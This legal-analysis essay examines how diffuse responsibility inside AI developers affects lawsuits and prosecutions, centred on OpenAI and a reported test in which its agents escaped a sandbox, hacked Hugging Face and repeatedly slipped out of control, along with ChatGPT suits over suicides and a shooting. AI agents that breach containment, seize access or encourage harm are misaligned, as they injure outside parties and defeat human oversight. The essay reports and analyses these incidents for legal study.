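Published procedures also do not show whether people followed them. An outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's documents how often leadership has rejected the advisory group's advice, whether the board has ever reversed a release, or what the CEO reads before deciding. Claims about who overruled whom have come from lawsuits and the press. There is also reason to expect the documents to look tidy, because OpenAI wrote its newer framework to meet legal requirements and its legal department oversees updates.

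Outside assessors may provide better evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from inside. They could report on how OpenAI's monitoring works in practice, although they must follow agreed rules on what they publish and when.

### Split teams, departures and subsidiaries

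The strongest evidence of diffusion at OpenAI concerns who assesses risk. In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By August 2026, senior staff in different teams were responsible for different subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputed the division of work by subject.

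That division could be a problem when a danger involves more than one subject. The Hugging Face attack required both hacking skill and the ability to pursue a goal for days without human direction. OpenAI had warned about that combination in its framework, but listed long-range autonomy as a topic for further research rather than one of the risks it tracked most closely. If different people assess the two abilities, each may find the model acceptable. But the reporting line OpenAI described gives one executive access to all the assessments. That executive would be an obvious person to examine under the senior manager rule, and could not answer a charge based on facts they knew by saying they were responsible for too many subjects.

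High turnover makes it less likely that anyone follows a risk from start to finish. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, all left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Members of the company's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, though leadership can reappoint them. However, people who leave can still testify, and the company keeps its records, so turnover protects a company mainly when the law requires one person to have known all the relevant facts.

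OpenAI's corporate structure is more complicated than its management structure. Under its newer framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and must comply with the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to allocate responsibility for risk internally. Its own board oversees those risks for EU purposes, but the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names the Foundation and a fourth entity, OpenAI Group PBC.

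So one company may have a legal duty while another company's directors can reverse the decision relevant to that duty. The framework's release procedure does not specify which company the CEO acts for when approving a model. A court would have to settle this from contracts and board papers, and a claimant who sued the wrong company might lose time or even the case. The obstacle is much smaller for a claimant who can sue several companies at once, particularly if the same executives run all of them.

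### Suppliers and customers

Responsibility also spreads outside the developer. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described AI products as the joint work of companies that supply one another with data, models and computing. Each company can see only part of the chain, up to a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". A model developer may know little about a customer's factory, and the customer may know little about how the developer tested the model.

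David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found a similar attitude among AI engineers. Many of the 27 they interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023) did not think it was their job, or within their power, to deal with the harms that ethics guidelines asked them to consider. They often thought this was the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain. Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common this attitude is, and a court need not accept it as an excuse, but it helps explain how a known problem can go unfixed.

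OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* divides responsibility in much the same way. It recommends that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. This is sensible, but in a case like the death in Leeds, the developer could blame the warehouse for relying on one alarm, and the warehouse could blame the developer for the gap in monitoring. Combining what one company's employees know would not solve that problem, because a different company might have the missing facts.

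The supply chain matters much less to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI developed the models, ran them and chose the task. Hugging Face was the victim and had not agreed to take part. The harder cases will involve agents from several companies working together.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the change. The law would first need a way to connect each action to a human or company behind it, which they call "thin" identification.

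Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose a register that would link every agent to an identified person or company. Arbel and colleagues go further and propose companies that AI agents run and humans own, so that every authorized action would carry the company's digital certificate. That would make actions easier to trace, but it could also put another thinly funded company between the developer and the victim unless the law made the owners or developers pay as well.

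### Work that AI agents do

OpenAI's agents now do a substantial amount of research that employees would once have done. It published its latest estimates on 18 November 2026 in the second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures, which cover research tasks that agents completed without human help, appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

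| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are success rates for work that researchers gave agents, so they do not mean agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. They range from 25% for writing the code that runs models for users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

The monitoring figure is the most relevant to liability. An agent watching a training run may be the first, and perhaps the only one, to detect a sign of danger. Even if a court combined everything the employees knew, that knowledge would not include the warning unless the agent had passed it to a human. The agent's logs might still prove that the company had the information and should have looked at it.

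OpenAI wrote in the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". If so, AI agents could concentrate responsibility in one respect, because a project that once needed a large team might need only two researchers, and a court would have fewer people to consider.

But those two researchers would know less about what had happened. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day, probably far more than anyone could check line by line. *Rose* might protect a researcher who never read the logs, but it would be less help to senior managers under the 2007 Act if they had organized the work so that nobody could read the logs.

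When no employee chose the step that caused a harm, it can be unclear whose act it was. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face identified about 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it. No human directed each one. OpenAI points out that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. DeBardeleben replies that human choices still defined the episode, because OpenAI told the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on a sandbox that failed. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI is describing the choice of target, while DeBardeleben is describing how OpenAI set up the system.

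Civil courts have been reluctant to accept that software is responsible for itself. In a 2024 Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. DeBardeleben also thinks the company should answer for what its agents do, since a penalty cannot deter a program with no career or freedom to lose. He adds that liability comes too late unless the company turns it into controls that apply before the agent acts. He recommends that the system proposing an action never be the only one to approve and audit it.

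Crimes that require intention are a harder case. American and British hacking offences generally require someone to access a computer intentionally or knowingly without permission. If no employee knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until the attack was over, a prosecutor might not be able to show that anyone had the required intent or knowledge. Combining what the employees knew would not help, because none of them knew about the intrusion while it was happening. A negligence claim about the human decision to run the test avoids this problem.

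## What the suits and investigations against AI developers show so far

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack challenges OpenAI's decision to run the test, so the state does not have to prove that anyone at the company meant the agents to break in. Florida and more than a dozen private claimants are also suing OpenAI, mostly over deaths and psychological harm they link to ChatGPT.

Diffusion has not visibly stopped any of these cases. Some claimants treat OpenAI as a single actor and do not try to identify the employee at fault. Others allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the important decisions himself. But most of the cases are still early, and a lawyer can draft a complaint without knowing exactly who did what. Diffusion is more likely to hinder claimants later, when they have to prove their allegations.

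| Case | Alleged link between OpenAI and the harm | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's civil suit (November 2026) | Testing dangerous models without proper oversight | Recently filed |
| Florida's criminal investigation (April 2026) | Aiding or counselling a mass shooting | No charges known |
| Florida's civil suit (June 2026) | Unsafe design, misleading claims, Altman's own decisions | In state court, no known ruling on an injunction |
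| Coordinated private suits in California (from August 2025) | Defective design, poor testing and warnings | Grouped before one court, no known verdict |
| Suits over the Florida State University shooting (from May 2026) | A chatbot that helped and encouraged the gunman | No known verdict |

### California and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July 2026. California then began an investigation, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and sued four months later for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim normally depends on what a particular employee was thinking.

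The California Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, names no executive. It attributes the attack to an "internal culture" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models.

The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one incident, agents reportedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. More than 80 incidents are harder to explain as one team's mistake than a single incident would be. But the count alone doesn't show how serious they were, because a loss of control could be anything from a minor breach of instructions to an attack on another company. The state complains that OpenAI has refused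 to give it detailed information about all the incidents.

California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign requires that somebody saw it, whereas a company can miss one because the information never reached the right person. California can allege both because its claims do not depend on which is true, but the difference could decide an English prosecution for gross negligence manslaughter.

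An allegation of bad culture is vague and easy for OpenAI to deny, so the state will need to support it with specific events, such as a deadline that shortened a safety check or a warning that managers rejected. The emails that two employees reportedly sent to executives before the attack would be much better evidence than a general description of the company's priorities.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. His quoted reply did not deny that OpenAI was responsible for its agents.

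His argument that every major lab has identified the same problem may help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than its competitors', but it also makes the danger look more foreseeable.

OpenAI may have a better defence on the extent of the harm, because public nuisance concerns harm to the public and Hugging Face is one company. The state answers that escaped agents could endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. It also points to similar attacks that OpenAI and others have since identified, including some on foreign government databases that held health information. A court will have to decide how much of this is a public nuisance rather than only a risk of one.

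### Florida's criminal investigation

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. A year later, Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reviewing conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, whom they identify as the gunman. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

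The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) cites a law under which someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible for it as the person who commits it. Florida's standard jury instructions require the helper to have consciously intended that the crime be committed. Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to find that intent in a human being.

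For OpenAI to be an accomplice to murder, someone whose intent counts as the company's would have had to want the shooting to happen, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. An engineer's knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave dangerous advice would not be enough. Nor would the combined knowledge of several employees, because working together does not make any of them an accomplice.

A charge under this theory would fail because the law requires intent, not because responsibility is diffused across the company. A programmer who had built and run the chatbot alone would have the same defence.

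Prosecutors might do better with an offence based on negligence, such as manslaughter by culpable negligence, which does not require intent to kill. They would then have to ask who designed the system for dealing with threats and whether that person's failings were serious enough to be a crime. Diffusion could matter much more in such a case.

The subpoena would help prosecutors investigate this. They demanded organizational charts listing OpenAI's executives, directors, department heads or senior managers, and the names, departments and roles of everyone working on ChatGPT, on 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and the day of the shooting. By comparing the three dates, they can see who left and who took over, so staff turnover should be less of an obstacle. However, a chart only shows who was formally in charge, and prosecutors would need emails or testimony to establish who actually made a decision.

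Prosecutors also demanded two years of policies and training materials on users who threaten themselves or others, and on when OpenAI contacts the police. These documents matter because software may have processed the conversations without any person reading them. In *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman injured in the shooting quotes OpenAI's description of a small team that reviews conversations in which the company's systems detect a plan to harm others. The team can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police.

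OpenAI published that description after the shooting, so its practice at the time may have been different. If a reviewer saw Ikner's messages and did nothing, prosecutors would have a person to question. If nobody saw them, the issue would be whether OpenAI was negligent in designing a system that left them unread.

On 1 June 2026 the Florida Attorney General described the investigation as ongoing. No charges against OpenAI seem to have followed.

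### Florida's case against Sam Altman

On the same day, Florida filed a civil suit against five OpenAI companies and Altman. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, *Office of the Attorney General vs. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), makes ten claims, including negligence, defective design and unfair trade practices. Nine are against both Altman and the companies. The other, fraudulent misrepresentation, is against only the companies, perhaps because the statements behind it come from OpenAI's marketing.

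Florida addresses diffusion by alleging that power at OpenAI was concentrated in Altman. It alleges that he personally directed the design of ChatGPT and its safety policies, and personally chose which features went into production. Its main example is GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. According to the state, OpenAI moved the launch up to beat Google by a day and cut testing from months to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, the state alleges, "Altman personally overruled them".

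If that is true, it matters much less that different teams knew about different dangers. Altman would have known that his specialists thought the testing was inadequate, and he could have delayed the release. OpenAI's published framework also gives its chief executive the final decision, although that version came after the launch of GPT-4o.

The allegation is worded more strongly than the evidence supports. The state gives no separate source for the sentence about Altman. The next sentence quotes a news article in which an unnamed employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. That is evidence that the launch was rushed, but it doesn't show who overruled whom. To show that, the state would need the messages in which staff asked for more time and the reply they received.

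Even if Altman did overrule them, the decision creates accountability for a particular harm only if it contributed to that harm. Florida lists five people it alleges used GPT-4o, and Ikner is not among them. If he used a different model, the hurried testing of GPT-4o would have little to do with the shooting.

Florida does not need to prove Altman's involvement to hold the companies liable, because they are liable for what their employees do at work. The state's consumer law also allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and it treats a practice as wilful if the defendant *should have known* it was unfair or deceptive. Scattered information is therefore a poor defence to a claim for that penalty. The state does not have to find an employee who put the warnings together if a reasonable company would have done so.

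The role of senior people matters more for punitive damages, which punish the defendant, than for damages that compensate the victim. In Florida, a claimant who seeks punitive damages from an employer over an employee's conduct generally has to show that the employer knowingly took part, that its officers, directors or managers knowingly approved, or that the employer was grossly negligent. California law similarly generally requires the involvement of an officer, director or managing agent. A company whose senior people knew little might therefore have to pay compensation but avoid a much larger award.

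Some of Florida's other allegations would be harder to use against OpenAI in a country with a narrower rule for attributing executives' acts to their company. The state alleges that in December 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4, when it had not approved all of them. In the Barclays case, the directors' ignorance helped the bank. A misled board would help the company less in an American civil case, because the chief executive's acts in the course of his job can already make it liable.

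Uthmeier called Altman "very central" to the alleged wrongdoing, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*. OpenAI replied that it trains its models to be safe and to refuse to help in some dangerous conversations. That reply describes ChatGPT's behavior but does not address the dispute over Altman's decisions.

### A request to restrict new models

The parties spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported. In September a federal judge sent it back because her court lacked jurisdiction over the state's claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

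On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wanted to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The state also sought the order against Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

According to Sutton's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the motion relies on the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, some of which happened without OpenAI's knowledge. Ignorance might help a defendant accused of an intentional crime, but it weakens a defendant's case against outside supervision. If OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, a judge may be less willing to rely on its assurances about the next test.

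OpenAI can object that Florida's June complaint was about ChatGPT and its users, and that it predated the Hugging Face attack. The state also argues that Altman's public support for slowing AI development amounts to an endorsement of the injunction. That seems a stretch, because an executive can want rules for the whole industry without agreeing that a Florida judge should restrict one company. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

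### Private suits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman in California. They alleged that Altman had overruled safety staff before the launch of GPT-4o. Other families and users brought similar cases.

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that these cases be coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that the judge had put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the court found that the cases shared questions of law and fact. A single court can now manage the exchange of evidence, so each family should not have to reconstruct OpenAI's decisions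 on its own.

The claimants mostly blame the product. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves. A product defect claim focuses on the product's design and what it did to the user, so the claimants may not need to know which engineer chose a feature.

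Claimants deal with OpenAI's corporate structure by suing most of the group. Madison Askins, the shooting survivor, sued six OpenAI companies and Altman in July 2026. She alleges that each company had a role, for example that the Foundation set safety policy, OpenAI OpCo handled daily operations and OpenAI Holdings owned the technology. *Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* names the same defendants in the same federal court. Each woman's lawyers can then use OpenAI's records to work out which company did what, and drop any that were not involved in the harm.

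Askins also alleges that Altman personally directed, approved, ratified or controlled important decisions about ChatGPT. Wording this broad is normal at the start of a case. Her lawyers will have to be more specific if the case reaches trial, because approving a safety policy is very different from running a company that has one.

In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that it fuelled his delusions about her. Her first claim against OpenAI is negligent entrustment, which applies when someone supplies a thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously.

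Within about a week of a woman suing OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep her alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, but it shows that a court can order a large company to act without first identifying which employee should have acted sooner.

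Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another October case, in which parents allege that the chatbot effectively practised medicine without a licence when it planned how their daughter should reduce her medication.

### Rulings so far

The rulings described above dealt with where cases should be heard, how to manage them and whether to lock an account. None depended on attribution, and neither did an April 2026 decision in a case over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI and Altman wanted the judge to dismiss the case because the family had also sued in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss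 or pause it because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot service Character.AI. She also sued Google, which did not run the service. A federal judge in Florida allowed claims against Google to continue, partly because the mother had alleged that it took a substantial part in building the product and knew about the danger.

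The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so her ruling does not establish that Google is liable. But the division of work between two companies did not get Google dismissed from the case at the start.

### Causation and the user's own choices

OpenAI's most promising defence in many of the private suits is that it did not cause the harm. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit, it blamed Adam Raine's death on his misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family has to show that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death despite those messages.

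The shooting cases may be harder. Askins alleges that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, but he could probably have found some of the help she describes elsewhere, such as information about guns and about when a campus building was busy. She might do better to argue that months of flattery and encouragement made an attack more likely, but she would need evidence that they influenced him. OpenAI can also argue that a deliberate murder breaks the legal link between a company's carelessness and the harm to the victims.

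These arguments do not depend on how many people work at OpenAI. They also apply much less to the Hugging Face attack, because it involved no outside user. California's case may therefore be simpler than a suit over something a customer did with ChatGPT.

Claiming that the harm was unforeseeable seems a weaker defence, because Florida can quote a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI warned that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. OpenAI can still argue that it could not have predicted what one user would do, but a civil court usually requires only that a company could foresee the general kind of harm. That test is much easier to meet than the one in *R v Rose*.

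### Speech and platform defences

The First Amendment protects a great deal of speech, including speech about violence, from government restriction and civil liability. A developer can argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, or that its users have a right to receive them. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage of the case. Another court might disagree, especially if the plaintiff objects to the ideas in an answer rather than to a design choice such as memory or the lack of an age check.

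OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the Raine case. This federal law generally protects websites from being treated as the publisher of material that someone else provided. It fits a social network better than ChatGPT, which composes its own answers. The defence might be stronger where the chatbot only repeated material from another website.

If either defence succeeded, a developer could escape liability even if one executive had known everything and made every decision. Neither defence obviously applies to agents that break into another company's computers.

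### Getting hold of the records

Diffusion may be most useful to a company before trial, when outsiders are still trying to find out who knew what. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also highlights the claim that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigations. Pusateri's account of constructive engagement is hard to reconcile with these allegations, and a judge may have to decide how much OpenAI must hand over.

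External messages are unlikely to show which team saw an alert or who decided to continue a test. Internal messages might, and in a company with many teams they could be in many places. Those teams also create records whenever they pass information to one another, while a business where one owner makes every decision may have nothing in writing.

Evidence can also come from unrelated disputes. Bennett and Holmes report in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Elon Musk sued OpenAI for allegedly betraying its original mission, and lost after a jury found that he had waited too long. But executives and former directors testified under oath in the case, and Florida uses some of that testimony, including a former director's statement that the board lacked confidence in the information it received.

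Federal investigators may obtain more documents. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not established that either company broke the law, but executives who have to testify under oath will find it harder to stay vague about who is responsible for what.

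### Settlement before judgment

A settlement can end a case before a court decides who was responsible. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia, the mother in the 2025 case, and several other families, so a jury never considered what Google knew or its part in the product.

OpenAI may have similar reasons to settle some of the death suits. A trial could make public internal messages that other claimants would use, and grieving families may prefer compensation to several more years in court. The attorneys general want changes to how OpenAI works as well as money, but they can settle too, as prosecutors did with Boeing. A settlement might leave OpenAI's account of who made the decisions untested.

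## Criminal rules that judge the organization itself

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI is partly a search for a guilty person. Investigators are examining what executives knew about ChatGPT's behaviour and what they intended by its design, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). Some criminal rules make that search unnecessary by allowing a court to combine what different employees knew, or to treat the way a company was run as the fault.

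Such rules matter most in cases like the imaginary release, where nobody put the evaluator's and the engineer's warnings together before the night worker in Leeds died. The senior manager rule does not help a prosecutor in that case, because no single manager committed an offence.

### Collective knowledge in American courts

US federal courts have applied vicarious liability to crimes since 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction over illegal rebates. In the Leeds case, however, no employee committed a crime that a court could attribute to the company. A court could still hold the company liable under the US doctrine of collective knowledge, which treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know.

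The leading case concerned a bank customer who withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984. Each time, he handed one teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The law required banks to report cash withdrawals above that amount and made it a crime to wilfully fail to do so. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until after a grand jury subpoenaed it.

The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and other employees knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. To find that the bank had acted wilfully, the jury also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide this, jurors could consider how the bank informed its staff about the law, whether it checked that they complied, and how it responded to warnings.

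In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit upheld the conviction of a bank whose two head tellers the jury had acquitted. The trial judge had told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. The First Circuit thought this instruction was necessary because large companies divide knowledge into compartments, and a company should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

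The prosecution may not have needed the doctrine, though. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to report one because the man was "a good customer". The bank had also sent every branch manager and head teller a memo explaining its reporting policy. The case is therefore a weaker precedent than it seems for convicting a company in which everyone was innocent.

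Federal prosecutors tested the doctrine on a much larger company, Pacific Gas and Electric, in a trial two years before the Camp Fire. One of the company's gas pipelines had exploded in San Bruno, California, in September 2010, killing eight people. Prosecutors charged the company with 27 violations of pipeline safety law, many of them involving missing or unreliable records. The jury convicted it of five of these violations and of obstructing the accident investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

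The safety offences had to be "knowing and willful". Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) reports that the government proved them through collective knowledge, without establishing that any particular employee had a guilty mind. In January 2017 the judge imposed a $3 million fine, the maximum, and five years' probation under an independent monitor. The Camp Fire happened during that probation, which is some evidence that the sentence was a weak deterrent.

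Steve Solow, a former head of environmental crimes at the Justice Department, thought the verdict was a serious departure. In *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, he called it the first decided case in decades in which a company was convicted of a knowing and wilful offence on this theory. Like the company, he objected that the theory lets prosecutors add up the innocent conduct of unnamed employees into a crime. If managers deliberately keep information apart, he argued, prosecutors can already rely on wilful blindness, which treats someone who avoids learning a fact as if they knew it.

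Solow also cites a libel case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court held that stories in the newspaper's files did not prove that the newspaper knew an advertisement was false, because someone responsible for publishing it had to have that knowledge. This could matter a good deal for AI developers. If an agent writes a warning in a log and no employee reads it, the warning is more like a story in the files than like something an employee knows, and the instruction in the bank case pooled only what employees knew.

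Later judges have been doubtful about collective knowledge even when people held the information. The D.C. Circuit (2010) set aside a civil fraud verdict against SAIC, a contractor that had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without disclosing possible conflicts of interest. The trial judge had told jurors to treat the knowledge of all the company's employees as "one collective pool of information". The appeals court objected that this would make the company liable for fraud even if its employees had merely failed to communicate and it had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts.

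But the D.C. Circuit also said that a contractor's structure could help prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth if it prevented the contractor from learning that its claims were false. The court read the bank case as one in which the proof of wrongful intent had depended on particular employees.

A Massachusetts case is closer to the Leeds death. A nursing home resident left the building in a wheelchair and died after falling down the front steps. She should have been wearing a device that set off an alarm at the door, but the order for it had disappeared from her treatment record, so the staff on duty did not know she needed one. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), the state's highest court held that prosecutors could not convict the company of involuntary manslaughter by combining several employees' conduct and knowledge, and that at least one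 employee had to be guilty.

Under that ruling, the developer would escape a manslaughter conviction for the imaginary release. Collective knowledge would help a prosecutor more if a statute made it a crime to conceal a known danger. If Congress required developers to tell customers about any known way a model can disable safety equipment unnoticed, and punished wilful failure to do so, the evaluator's and engineer's knowledge would together amount to knowledge of such a danger. The prosecutor would still have to prove wilfulness, and the fact that two employees each properly reported a problem does not suggest flagrant indifference. The case would be much stronger if the company had ignored earlier near misses.

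### Negligence and culture in Australian law

Australia's federal Criminal Code has a separate rule for offences that require negligence. A court can find a company negligent even if no individual was, by aggregating the conduct of any number of its employees, agents or officers and viewing it as a whole. The English Court of Appeal refused to aggregate conduct in this way after the Southall rail crash.

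The Code also allows a court to infer negligence if the prohibited conduct was largely due to inadequate management or supervision, or to a failure to provide adequate systems for getting relevant information to the people who needed it. The imaginary release closely fits this description, because the test result reached the committee as half a line in a summary and the list of monitoring gaps never reached it.

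Imperfect communication alone would not make the company guilty, because negligence under the Code means falling so far short of the care a reasonable person would take, with so high a risk of harm, that the conduct deserves criminal punishment. The developer could argue that its testing programme was sensible and that nobody could have expected these two problems to coincide. A jury might accept this, but it would be deciding how careless the company had been rather than which employee to blame.

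To prove intention, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecutor has to show that the company authorized or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can do this through the board, a senior manager or "corporate culture", which the Code defines as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice within the company or the relevant part of it. For corporate culture, the prosecutor must show either that the culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

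California alleges that OpenAI's internal culture put growth ahead of safety. In the American civil suit, this allegation is background to the decision to keep testing, but in an Australian prosecution a similar allegation could help prove the company's state of mind. A general preference for speed does not show that a company tolerated hacking, but leaving a test running after agents had repeatedly broken into other people's computers might.

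Companies' lawyers tend to dislike this way of establishing guilt. McNeill (2025), in *Getting corporates in the dock*, criticizes a wider trend towards treating corporate culture as culpable, which in his view puts deterrence and ease of prosecution ahead of fairness. The criticism is partly justified when culture is used to prove intention. A court may infer the "attitude" of a company with thousands of employees from a few emails, and tolerating small breaches is not the same as wanting a serious one. The criticism is much weaker against aggregated negligence, because it is reasonable to expect a company that sells a product to make sure its safety staff talk to each other.

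The Australian Law Reform Commission reported in 2020 that courts had hardly considered the Australian provisions, although they had applied to federal offences generally since 2001. Parliament had also excluded them from much of financial services and competition law, where many of the largest companies face legal action. Most homicide prosecutions are brought under state or territory law, so the provisions might not cover a death like the one in Leeds. They are well designed for prosecuting a large AI developer, but nobody knows how they would work in practice.

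### Reading intent from a company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has developed a theory of corporate intent called "systems intentionality". Under this theory, a company shows what it intends through the systems it adopts and operates, regardless of anyone's private thoughts. If a financial company's software keeps charging fees to customers who have died, the company intends to charge them even if no employee decided to, because its system works that way and the company continues to use it.

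Knowledge can be inferred in a similar way, since some systems make sense only if the company knows certain facts. The first wrong charge may be a mistake, but the inference of intent becomes stronger each time the company sees the result and leaves the system unchanged.

In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered a college whose agents signed up students for online courses paid for with government loans. The college had phoned new students to check that they were suitable, and had withdrawn inactive students before they became liable for the debt. When enrolments fell, it dropped both safeguards. Many people were left owing money for courses they never really started.

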